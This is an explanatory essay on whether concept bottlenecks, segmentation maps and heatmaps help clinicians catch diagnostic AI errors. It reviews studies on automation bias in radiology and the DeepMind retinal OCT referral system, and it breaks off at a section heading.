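# Do checkable intermediate outputs help clinicians catch diagnostic AI errors?

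## What a checkable intermediate output is and how it could expose an error

Diagnostic AI systems take medical data, such as an X-ray or an ultrasound image, and return a diagnosis, a grade of severity or a measurement. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from many labelled examples and produce an answer through a long series of calculations that no clinician can follow. In hospitals, the doctor usually sees the system's answer and makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the doctor notices when the answer is wrong, and the answer alone gives the doctor little information for judging that.

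Some developers build systems that show an *intermediate output*, a result produced between the input and the diagnosis. One system for retinal scans shows a segmentation map, an image in which every point is labeled as a tissue or structure. Concept bottleneck models list named clinical findings, such as the bone spurs used to grade knee arthritis. A clinician who doesn't know why a network returned "severe arthritis" can still look at the X-ray and see that a bone spur on the system's list isn't there.

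### Three displays that look alike

Information shown beside a diagnosis on the screen can relate to it in three different ways, and nobody can tell from the screen alone which one applies.

A system may compute the diagnosis from the intermediate output alone, a design called a *bottleneck*. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe models of the form f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into values for a set of named findings and f turns those values into the diagnosis. It follows from this formula that scans with identical values must get identical diagnoses, and that when a user edits a value, the model recomputes the diagnosis from the edited list.

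A parallel output, by contrast, is one the system produces from the same image alongside the diagnosis, and the diagnosis would be the same without it. Wang and Mainardi (2026), in *Medical Imaging Fusing Vision Transformer*, built an example for cancer of the larynx. A classifier labels an endoscope image benign or malignant, with 82% accuracy on 1,709 test images, while a separate program outlines the suspicious area in the same image. Wang and Mainardi present the outline as an explanation of the classifier's decision, but the design does not connect the two. The outline could match the lesion exactly even if the classifier had responded to a reflection at the edge of the frame.

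The system in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) ties the diagnosis and the segmentation more closely. Each has its own branch, but both branches use the same encoder, the part of a network that turns the image into numbers. Sharing an encoder probably makes both more likely to be wrong together, but an error in one doesn't guarantee an error in the other. Koh and colleagues point out that when a model has separate branches, editing its displayed findings doesn't change the diagnosis. They also describe a hybrid that computes the diagnosis from both the findings and the raw image. Correcting the findings has some effect on that diagnosis, but the image can still influence it directly.

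A heatmap is a coloured overlay, made after the prediction, that estimates which parts of the image influenced the model's answer. Its value depends on *faithfulness*, which is how closely the display matches what the model used to reach that answer. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguish this from *plausibility*, or agreement with what an expert would point to, in *Evaluating Explainability*. If a flawed classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by information in the background of the image, a heatmap that highlights the background is implausible but faithful. The more worrying case is the reverse, in which a heatmap highlights a tumour that the model ignored.

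Researchers test a heatmap's faithfulness by hiding the highlighted regions and checking whether the model's confidence falls, but these tests are unreliable. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a breast MRI classifier. When they painted regions black, one of the best methods barely beat a random ranking (0.346 against 0.355, where lower is better). When they instead blocked regions inside the network, the same method beat a random ranking by a wide margin (0.336 against 0.512).

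Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, audited models that give written answers to questions about chest X-rays. They hid small patches of each image one at a time and recorded how much the answer changed. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma and in one general-purpose model, heatmap values tended to be slightly lower where hiding a patch changed the answer more, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but only because it hardly used the image, giving the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time. Two conventional X-ray classifiers passed the audit's localisation tests, so heatmaps can highlight the right regions, but a clinician can't tell from a heatmap whether it does.

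Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue from definitions that when a second, simpler model is used to explain the first, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a second model that matched the first completely would leave nothing to explain. That conclusion seems a little too strong, since a summary can leave out most of a calculation and still be right about the part it includes. But the argument does mean that whoever supplies the heatmap has to show that it is faithful to the model.

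So only a bottleneck guarantees by construction that the diagnosis depends on the intermediate output. It doesn't guarantee that the output is based on the right evidence. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that users of existing models struggle to verify whether a predicted concept rests on the right part of the image. The screen may also show less information than the model uses. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) coloured each of six findings blue or grey, and had to warn participants that the same combination of detected findings could lead to different classifications.

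In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) think an explanation helps only so far as it lets the user verify the answer, and that its faithfulness to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to a single decision. Their main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a path to the exit and highlights it. The user can trace the highlighted path far faster than they could search for one, and how the AI found it makes no difference. On this view, an outline from a parallel program could also help, even though the diagnosis doesn't depend on it, if it directs the clinician to a lesion they would have missed.

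When a system produces an outline in parallel with its diagnosis, the outline does seem useful for showing the clinician where on the scan to check the diagnosis. But if the outline is wrong, the clinician can't infer that the diagnosis was based on that error, because the system is designed to make the diagnosis without using the outline.

### Four steps to a caught error

Even with a true bottleneck, a clinician catches an error only if four conditions are met. The intermediate output must be visibly wrong when the diagnosis is wrong, and the clinician must look at it, recognise the fault, and then reject or correct the diagnosis. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so clinicians can still catch few errors even when each step is fairly likely.

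In this invented example, an AI misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 cases. Without an intermediate output, the clinician would follow the AI every time. The output has a visible fault in 60 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong and in 90 of the 900 it gets right.

| | AI wrong (100 cases) | AI right (900 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Output shows a visible fault | 60 | 90 |
| Clinician inspects it (half) | 30 | 45 |
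| Clinician recognises the fault (80%) | 24 | 36 |
| Clinician rejects the diagnosis (90% and 25%) | about 22 | 9 |

The clinician catches about 22 of the 100 errors but makes 9 new ones by rejecting correct diagnoses, so about 87 errors remain. This assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis then arrives at the right one, which is optimistic when there are more than two options. Inspecting every case would double both figures, to about 43 errors caught and 18 created.

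The balance between errors caught and errors created also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it misdiagnosed only 10 cases in 1,000 and every other rate stayed the same, the clinician would catch about 2 errors and create about 10. At these rates, the display does net harm when the AI's error rate is below about 4.4%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem for much the same reason, since false alarms count as well as hits.

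The number of errors that leave a visible trace varies greatly, and some errors cannot leave one. A bottleneck model can produce a correct map or list and then draw the wrong diagnosis from it. The list may also have no entry for the sign that decides the diagnosis. And an intermediate output can itself be what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong".

Results from Bogani and colleagues show the size of the first problem in a model outside medicine, which classifies emails as fraudulent or legitimate. The model classified 92.3% of test emails correctly using its own predicted concepts, and 93% when given the annotated true values instead. A user who corrected every concept perfectly would therefore have raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, leaving 7% of emails misclassified.

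Correcting a model's wrong concepts can improve its diagnoses from medical images. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports a simulation that replaced every wrong concept with the true one before a cancer imaging model made its diagnosis. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. These gains are upper limits because the simulation assumed that someone already knew which concepts were wrong, whereas clinicians would have to look for the errors and recognise them.

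Clinicians may not check an intermediate output even when they can. In the two experiments by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the participants who could change the model's concepts never changed one. They may have looked and been satisfied, though every participant met some wrong predictions. Clinicians also have less time than paid volunteers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. All of these conditions apply to a clinician using a good AI near the end of a shift on a busy ward.

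Recognising a fault also requires a correct answer that people can agree on. Two members of Bogani and colleagues' team independently marked which concepts were present in the test items. They agreed on 90% of the judgements for photographs of birds, where the concepts included a striped chest, but on only 74% for emails, where one concept was an "operational tone". If careful annotators disagree that often, a user who overrules the model may be making a different judgement rather than correcting an error.

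A clinician who acts on an intermediate output can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. Fok and Weld would call the 90 faulty outputs in the right-hand column of the table "right for the wrong reason", and they expect some users to reject the correct answer along with the bad explanation. There is little evidence so far that people do this. In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues found that participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit followed correct predictions less often as the number of wrong concepts grew. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed from the trend among participants who could edit (p = .042).

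### Telling caught errors from mere agreement

The clinician in the table follows the AI unless something stops them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a tumour because the software left it unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy patient because of a false mark.

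Automation bias is a tendency, but researchers can only count behaviour in an experiment. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In the invented example, the 78 uncaught errors are over-reliance and the 9 new ones are under-reliance. Fok and Weld object to definitions that depend on the outcome, because someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the one occasion it fails. They would rather ask whether the user had reason to expect the AI to do better. That is a fair point about blame, but the outcome still matters when counting caught errors, since a missed tumour harms the patient even if it was sensible to defer.

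Researchers need to report clinicians' accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because an overall figure can hide a display's failure to help clinicians catch errors. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time and a display makes clinicians two percentage points more accurate on those cases but 18 points less accurate on the others, their overall accuracy stays the same even though they have become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

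In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the decision support suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it did not. Over-reliance may not explain the whole difference, because cases that an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance more directly, by how often people accept correct and incorrect advice that differs from their initial decision. This excludes cases where people already agreed with the AI and so did not rely on it.

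A study can isolate the effect of a segmentation map by comparing clinicians who see a diagnosis and the map with clinicians who get *label-only support*, AI help that shows only the predicted diagnosis. Clinicians who see both may well do better than clinicians who work alone, but the diagnosis could account for all of the improvement. Bogani and colleagues criticise an earlier study of dermatology experts on this ground because it had no unaided group, no label-only group and no group that saw concepts without being able to change them, so nobody could separate the effects.

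In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation made of similar training images and heatmaps. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The estimate alone accounted for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. Without the middle stage, the study could not have separated the effect of the estimate from that of the explanation. The further 1.4-day improvement with the explanation was not statistically significant in so small a group, and some participants did worse with the explanation than without it. Average confidence rose both when the estimate was added and when the explanation was added.

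## Mammograms and acute respiratory failure: wrong AI advice with and without heatmaps

The fetal-age study averaged the clinicians' errors over all the scans, so it can't show how they did on the scans the model got most wrong. Researchers who want to know that usually choose the cases, decide which ones the "AI" will get wrong, and let participants believe the advice comes from a working system.

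### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

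| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience helped when it was wrong, but even the most experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average, gave the right category less than half the time.

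These falls are probably not a good estimate of what happens in a clinic. Readers saw an AI suggestion every time they rated a mammogram, so there is no unaided score for the 12 mammograms, which may have been harder than the rest. The AI was also simulated, and its error rate of 30% in the later cases was very high. The falls could be larger in a clinic, because readers who see fewer errors may be less suspicious and follow wrong advice more often. But a radiologist with a real patient has more to lose by copying a wrong answer, which could make them smaller.

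The radiologists in this experiment had a kind of explanation available, a heatmap they could switch on and off. It appears in pictures of the interface in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The heatmap didn't prevent the fall in accuracy, but no group worked without it, so the experiment can't show whether it made the fall larger or smaller.

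*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, used commercial software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms and gives each one a score. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the software. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often with the software (0.44 times a second, against 0.47 without it), which suggests that they searched less thoroughly.

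On the 14 normal cases that the software wrongly flagged, the same readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. A news report, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a lesion when working alone, but only two did when the software displayed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. Since the readers passed more images in both sets of cases, part of the lost sensitivity could come from a general shift towards passing images when the software was on.

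A false alarm is much easier to check than a miss because it puts a mark on the image that the reader can inspect and dismiss. When the software misses a cancer, no mark shows where it is, so the reader has to search the whole image unaided. Marks seem to discourage that search. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast. They were also more accurate overall.

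Radiologists can also overrule AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI.

### Boxes, heatmaps and lists beside a wrong answer

If a bare label gives readers nothing to check, showing them where the AI found the abnormality should help. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Six radiologists read all 90 in each of four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a sham AI labelled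 each image "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong on 12, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. In the last session, it also drew a box around the suspicious region on every image it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist from the analysis for having partly seen through the cover story.

Readers missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% of the time with the wrong label, and 20.7% of the time with the wrong label in the session with boxes. The last two figures differed significantly (p = 0.04), and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a box reduces the harm of wrong advice.

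But the box appeared only on images that the AI called abnormal, so none of the four missed cancers had one, and the readers can't have caught these errors by inspecting a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, which left the readers more attention for the images without one. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the session with boxes always came last, when the readers were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time. The improvement also amounts to only two or three of the 20 readings per session (five readers for each of four cancers).

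The eight false alarms are a better test of checking, because the AI had drawn a box around healthy tissue that the radiologists could examine. They recommended unnecessary scans in 51.4% of these readings without AI, 86.0% with the label alone and 80.5% with the box. The difference between the label alone and the box was not significant (p = 0.19). The rate was also 80.5% in a session without boxes, when the radiologists believed that nobody would save the AI's results.

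Readers may need expertise to dismiss a wrong mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. This is weak evidence because each group had only three readers, but it fits the idea that readers must know what a harmless variation looks like to recognize that a mark on one is wrong.

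In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammogram examinations, with suggestions from a supposed AI that was wrong on 8 of the 30 breasts. One group saw only the suggested category, a comparison that most of these studies lack. A second group could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of the attributes behind the suggestion, such as the shape, margin and density of a mass. Across the whole experiment, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three groups.

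They opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they had the option, often before they looked at the suggestion, but viewed the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. The attribute chart comes closest to a list of clinical findings, but because they rarely looked at it for long, its failure here can't show whether such a list helps someone who reads it. A senior radiologist had made up both the heatmaps and the attribute scores by hand, so neither came from a model that was really making a mistake.

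The experiment's groups are also too small to exclude a modest benefit from heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, but they divided the radiologists among seven groups, an average of about 13 in each. Four of those groups tested whether videos about AI's strengths and weaknesses made a difference, and they didn't. When radiologists consulted wrong advice and still gave the right answer, they spent 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds overall.

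In a study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, heatmaps roughly halved how often wrong AI recommendations misled radiologists. For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps. They had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), when radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they saw it after deciding, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 readings without a heatmap and 31 of 180 with one.

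The effect is large enough to take seriously, but two features of the design may have inflated it. First, the phase with heatmaps came last, as in Bernstein's study. Second, the researchers altered the model's recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still reflected its original answer. A radiologist might therefore have noticed that a faint heatmap didn't match an alarming category. When a model is really wrong, its heatmap will usually agree with its wrong answer. So the study may have measured how well radiologists notice a conflict between two displays, which is easier than catching an error when the displays agree.

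Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, is wary of heatmaps. In a commentary for trainees, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### A randomised trial with biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments and the one with the most informative heatmaps. In this trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure. Accuracy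 was the share of these judgements that were correct.

Clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six of the other seven cases came with an AI's predictions, three from standard models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a heatmap on the X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

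The biased models imitated a common fault in medical AI, in which a network relies on a shortcut learned from its training data instead of signs of the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps exposed this fault by highlighting features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the terms used earlier, these heatmaps were implausible but faithful, which is the kind that should help a clinician most.

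The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance far more than standard predictions helped it. Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased models and recovered 2.3 of them when heatmaps were added, which was not a statistically significant difference. Heatmaps also added about 1.5 points with the standard models. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to detect faulty predictions, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models than with the standard ones, but it was only slightly larger.

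Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect", but the confidence interval for the 2.3 points, −2.7 to 7.2, allows for other conclusions. Heatmaps could have undone nearly two thirds of the harm or increased it by about a quarter. It looks very unlikely that they undid all of it, but they may have undone part. The trial therefore gives hospitals little evidence about whether showing or hiding heatmaps is safer.

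Still, the heatmaps visibly highlighted the wrong things, and most of the damage remained. There are several likely reasons.

A viewer can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model has used bone density, let alone that it has used it as a stand-in for age. Clinicians have to work that out, and can do so only if they know that models take shortcuts of this kind. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who doesn't know this may mistake a patch in an odd place for an imprecise drawing. Knowing it may not be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI literacy.

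A clinician who spots the shortcut learns that the model has a bad reason for its prediction, but not whether the patient has pneumonia. People over 80 do get pneumonia, so the prediction could still be right. The heatmap gives no hint of what the X-ray shows, so the clinician can only set the prediction aside and diagnose the patient unaided, at clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73%. Some clinicians may have preferred a doubtful prediction to none.

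A heatmap over the lungs would have been just as hard to interpret. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made this argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). When a model predicts pneumonia and the heatmap highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to the cloudy tissue that doctors look for, to the outline of the heart, or to some texture left by the X-ray machine. All of these lie in the same highlighted area, and viewers tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that such explanations can't reassure anyone about an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model instead.

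Their argument is compatible with using heatmaps in that testing. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that turned out, on inspection, to rely partly on whether a priest had visited. Researchers have also used heatmaps to look for shortcuts in models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images. Researchers can look for a pattern across hundreds of images with no patient waiting, whereas a clinician sees one heatmap and has to decide whether anything odd in it matters.

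### What 51 studies measured

Most research on explanations does not test whether clinicians catch errors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of imaging AI. At the last stage, they excluded 90 papers because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanation. Of the 51 remaining studies, 37 used heatmaps or similar displays of which inputs mattered. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

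Clinicians mostly liked the explanations. Understanding improved in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and trust improved in 24 of the 33 that measured it directly. These results were largely clinicians' own ratings, which can be inaccurate. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood a display better than they did.

Only six studies explicitly tested whether an explanation keeps clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, which the reviewers call safety. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. Both positive results came from displays designed to prompt clinicians to deliberate, by showing similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis.

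The other four studies don't all count against explanations to the same degree. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though some of its predictions were deliberately wrong. That rate is worrying, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the agreement. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with several levels of detail from the AI, and they were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest form of AI support. This is stronger evidence of harm, because the study varied the display itself. In the mixed study, with six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in correct and incorrect predictions alike. In the null study, adding coloured heatmaps to the predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

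Ud Din and colleagues also count 23 of 34 studies in which explanations improved diagnostic decisions, but they accepted studies that compared an explained AI with no AI at all, so some of the improvement may not come from the explanations. In one of the 23, Weina Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The reviewers list the full six-point rise among the positive results for explanations, but 5.2 points came from the prediction alone, and the last 0.8 was not statistically significant, much as in the fetal-age study. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

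The reviewers think that heatmaps have done worst and that other types of explanation, including those built on clinical concepts, show more promise. Their evidence for this ranking is thin. The study they treat as the most rigorous compared heatmaps with images altered in ways that would have changed the AI's answer, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. Their best comparison for concept-based explanations concerns prostate MRI. In two studies with ten radiologists each, heatmap-style explanations got poor ratings or failed to improve detection, while in another, seven radiologists with interactive, concept-based explanations reported better understanding and scored lesions more accurately. The reviewers acknowledge that these studies also differed in design.

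### Heatmaps are not intermediate outputs

A developer of tissue maps or lists of findings could accept all of this but argue that it doesn't apply to their displays. Those displays describe the patient, for example by reporting fluid under the retina, and a clinician can check that description against the scan. A clinician can't check a heatmap this way, because an X-ray doesn't show which pixels influenced the network.

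The objection holds for the third step of catching an error, recognising the fault. Jabbour's clinicians had to infer a hidden association with age from a bright patch on the heatmap, whereas clinicians routinely check scans for named findings. Correcting a false finding in a bottleneck model also produces a new diagnosis, but the heatmap left Jabbour's clinicians to start again.

It is much weaker for the other steps. A clinician has to look at a list of findings before it can help, and the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment rarely opened theirs. The wrong label also appears on the screen with an intermediate output, as it does with a heatmap, and the label is what lowered the accuracy of Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. Clinical vocabulary does not prevent false confidence either. The explanations in the mixed safety study raised confidence in wrong predictions too, even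 though they included scores for named attributes of the image.

Location marks are an intermediate case. The box in Bernstein's study marked an area as suspicious, which the radiologists could check, but they still accepted most of the false alarms. They had also judged half of these cases abnormal without AI, so these chests looked abnormal to begin with. On such images, a person can inspect the right spot and still agree with the mistake. A segmentation map or a list of findings will have the same problem when it reports a sign that clinicians often misread.

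## Retinal scans: a diagnosis made from a tissue map

The best-known medical AI with a segmentation map as its bottleneck diagnoses diseases of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which researchers at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to decide how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist.

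### From scan to map to referral

The system starts with an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which works like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. Each scan consists of 128 slices, which together cover a block of tissue 6 mm wide, 6 mm long and 2.3 mm deep around the centre of the retina. Clinicians normally scroll through these slices, looking for signs such as fluid between the layers of the retina.

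A segmentation network turns the scan into a map by giving every point one of 15 labels, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. It learned from 877 scans. People labelled only about three slices of each by hand, which was roughly as much work as labelling 21 whole scans.

A classification network then receives only the map. It estimates the probability of each of several diseases and suggests one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. The most urgent disease it detects determines the referral. De Fauw and colleagues trained this network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, running each scan through the segmentation network and pairing the resulting map with the patient's diagnosis. They acknowledge that the design may not suit diseases whose signs can't be represented with one label per point.

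Some regions of a scan are too unclear for anyone to tell which tissue they show. The system therefore has five versions of the segmentation network, and each draws its own map of the scan. The maps agree where the image is clear and differ where it is ambiguous. A clinician can play the maps as a video in a viewer to see which regions change between them. Five versions of the classification network then assess the maps, and the system combines their results.

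De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the correct referral. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The system made 55 wrong referrals, an error rate of 5.5%. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

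The researchers also trained a network to go from the scan to the referral without a map. Its error rate was 5.5% too. For these diseases, basing the diagnosis on a map that clinicians can inspect did not measurably reduce accuracy.

### A scanner the system had never seen

All of these scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. When De Fauw and colleagues ran the system on 116 patients' scans from a Heidelberg Engineering machine, whose images look quite different, the share of wrong referrals rose to 46.6%.

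The maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled the unfamiliar-looking tissue as additional layers of the retina, and its five versions had produced very different maps. The researchers hand-labelled slices from 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the segmentation network on both the old and new scans, leaving the classification network unchanged. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or four wrong referrals.

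Since only the segmentation network had changed, nearly all of the extra errors must have started there. The classification network could diagnose these patients well once it received good maps. In a network that goes directly from scan to referral, the same failure would have shown up only as many wrong referrals, and fixing it would probably have required many new scans with confirmed diagnoses. De Fauw and colleagues needed no such scans for training. The repair was less complete for a third machine, made by Zeiss, where retraining reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8% on a small set of 61 scans, but they had hand-labelled only six scans for that attempt.

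The tissue maps helped the developers find the cause of the errors, but the developers didn't need the maps to notice them. They knew that the scanner was new, and they had confirmed diagnoses for 116 patients, which showed that nearly half the referrals were wrong. A clinician has one patient, no confirmed diagnosis and usually no reason to suspect a fault.

A clinician who looked at one of these maps would probably have noticed the problem anyway, because a retina doesn't have extra layers. The 55 wrong referrals in the original test are a harder case, since the system made them on scans from a familiar machine. The paper's main results don't include the number that came with a visibly wrong map, so it is unclear how many a careful clinician could have caught.

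De Fauw and colleagues suggest that the viewer may let clinicians discard a diagnosis when the system has obviously failed, for instance because a poor image has produced a bad map. But they excluded scans with severe flaws or a very weak signal, so their test contained few such failures. The eight experts also worked without the system, so the 2018 study did not test whether clinicians who see the map reject more wrong referrals.

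### Faulty maps beside correct diagnoses

Faulty maps are a useful warning of a wrong diagnosis only if they are much less common when the diagnosis is right. *Validation and Clinical Applicability of Whole-Volume Automated Segmentation of Optical Coherence Tomography* (Wilson, Chopra and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how often specialists find fault with such maps. The study's model marked four signs of disease, including two kinds of fluid, on scans of 173 Moorfields patients. Of these, 107 had wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels leak into the retina, and 66 had diabetic macular oedema, a swelling caused by diabetes. Two graders marked the same signs by hand, taking up to 50 hours per scan.

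Three retinal experts then gave a neutral or positive rating to 78% of the model's maps and 89% of the human ones. The model did worse on macular degeneration (53% to 87% neutral or positive) than on diabetic oedema (86% to 92%).

The experts disliked about 22% of the model's maps, four times the share of referrals that De Fauw's system got wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wilson's patients all had one of two diseases and some were already having treatment. But if faulty maps are several times as common as wrong referrals, most of them must accompany correct referrals. A clinician who rejected the AI's answer whenever the map looked wrong would then mostly reject correct answers. The experts also disliked 11% of the human maps, which suggests that some of the faults they saw were differences of opinion.

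### Optometrists with and without the map

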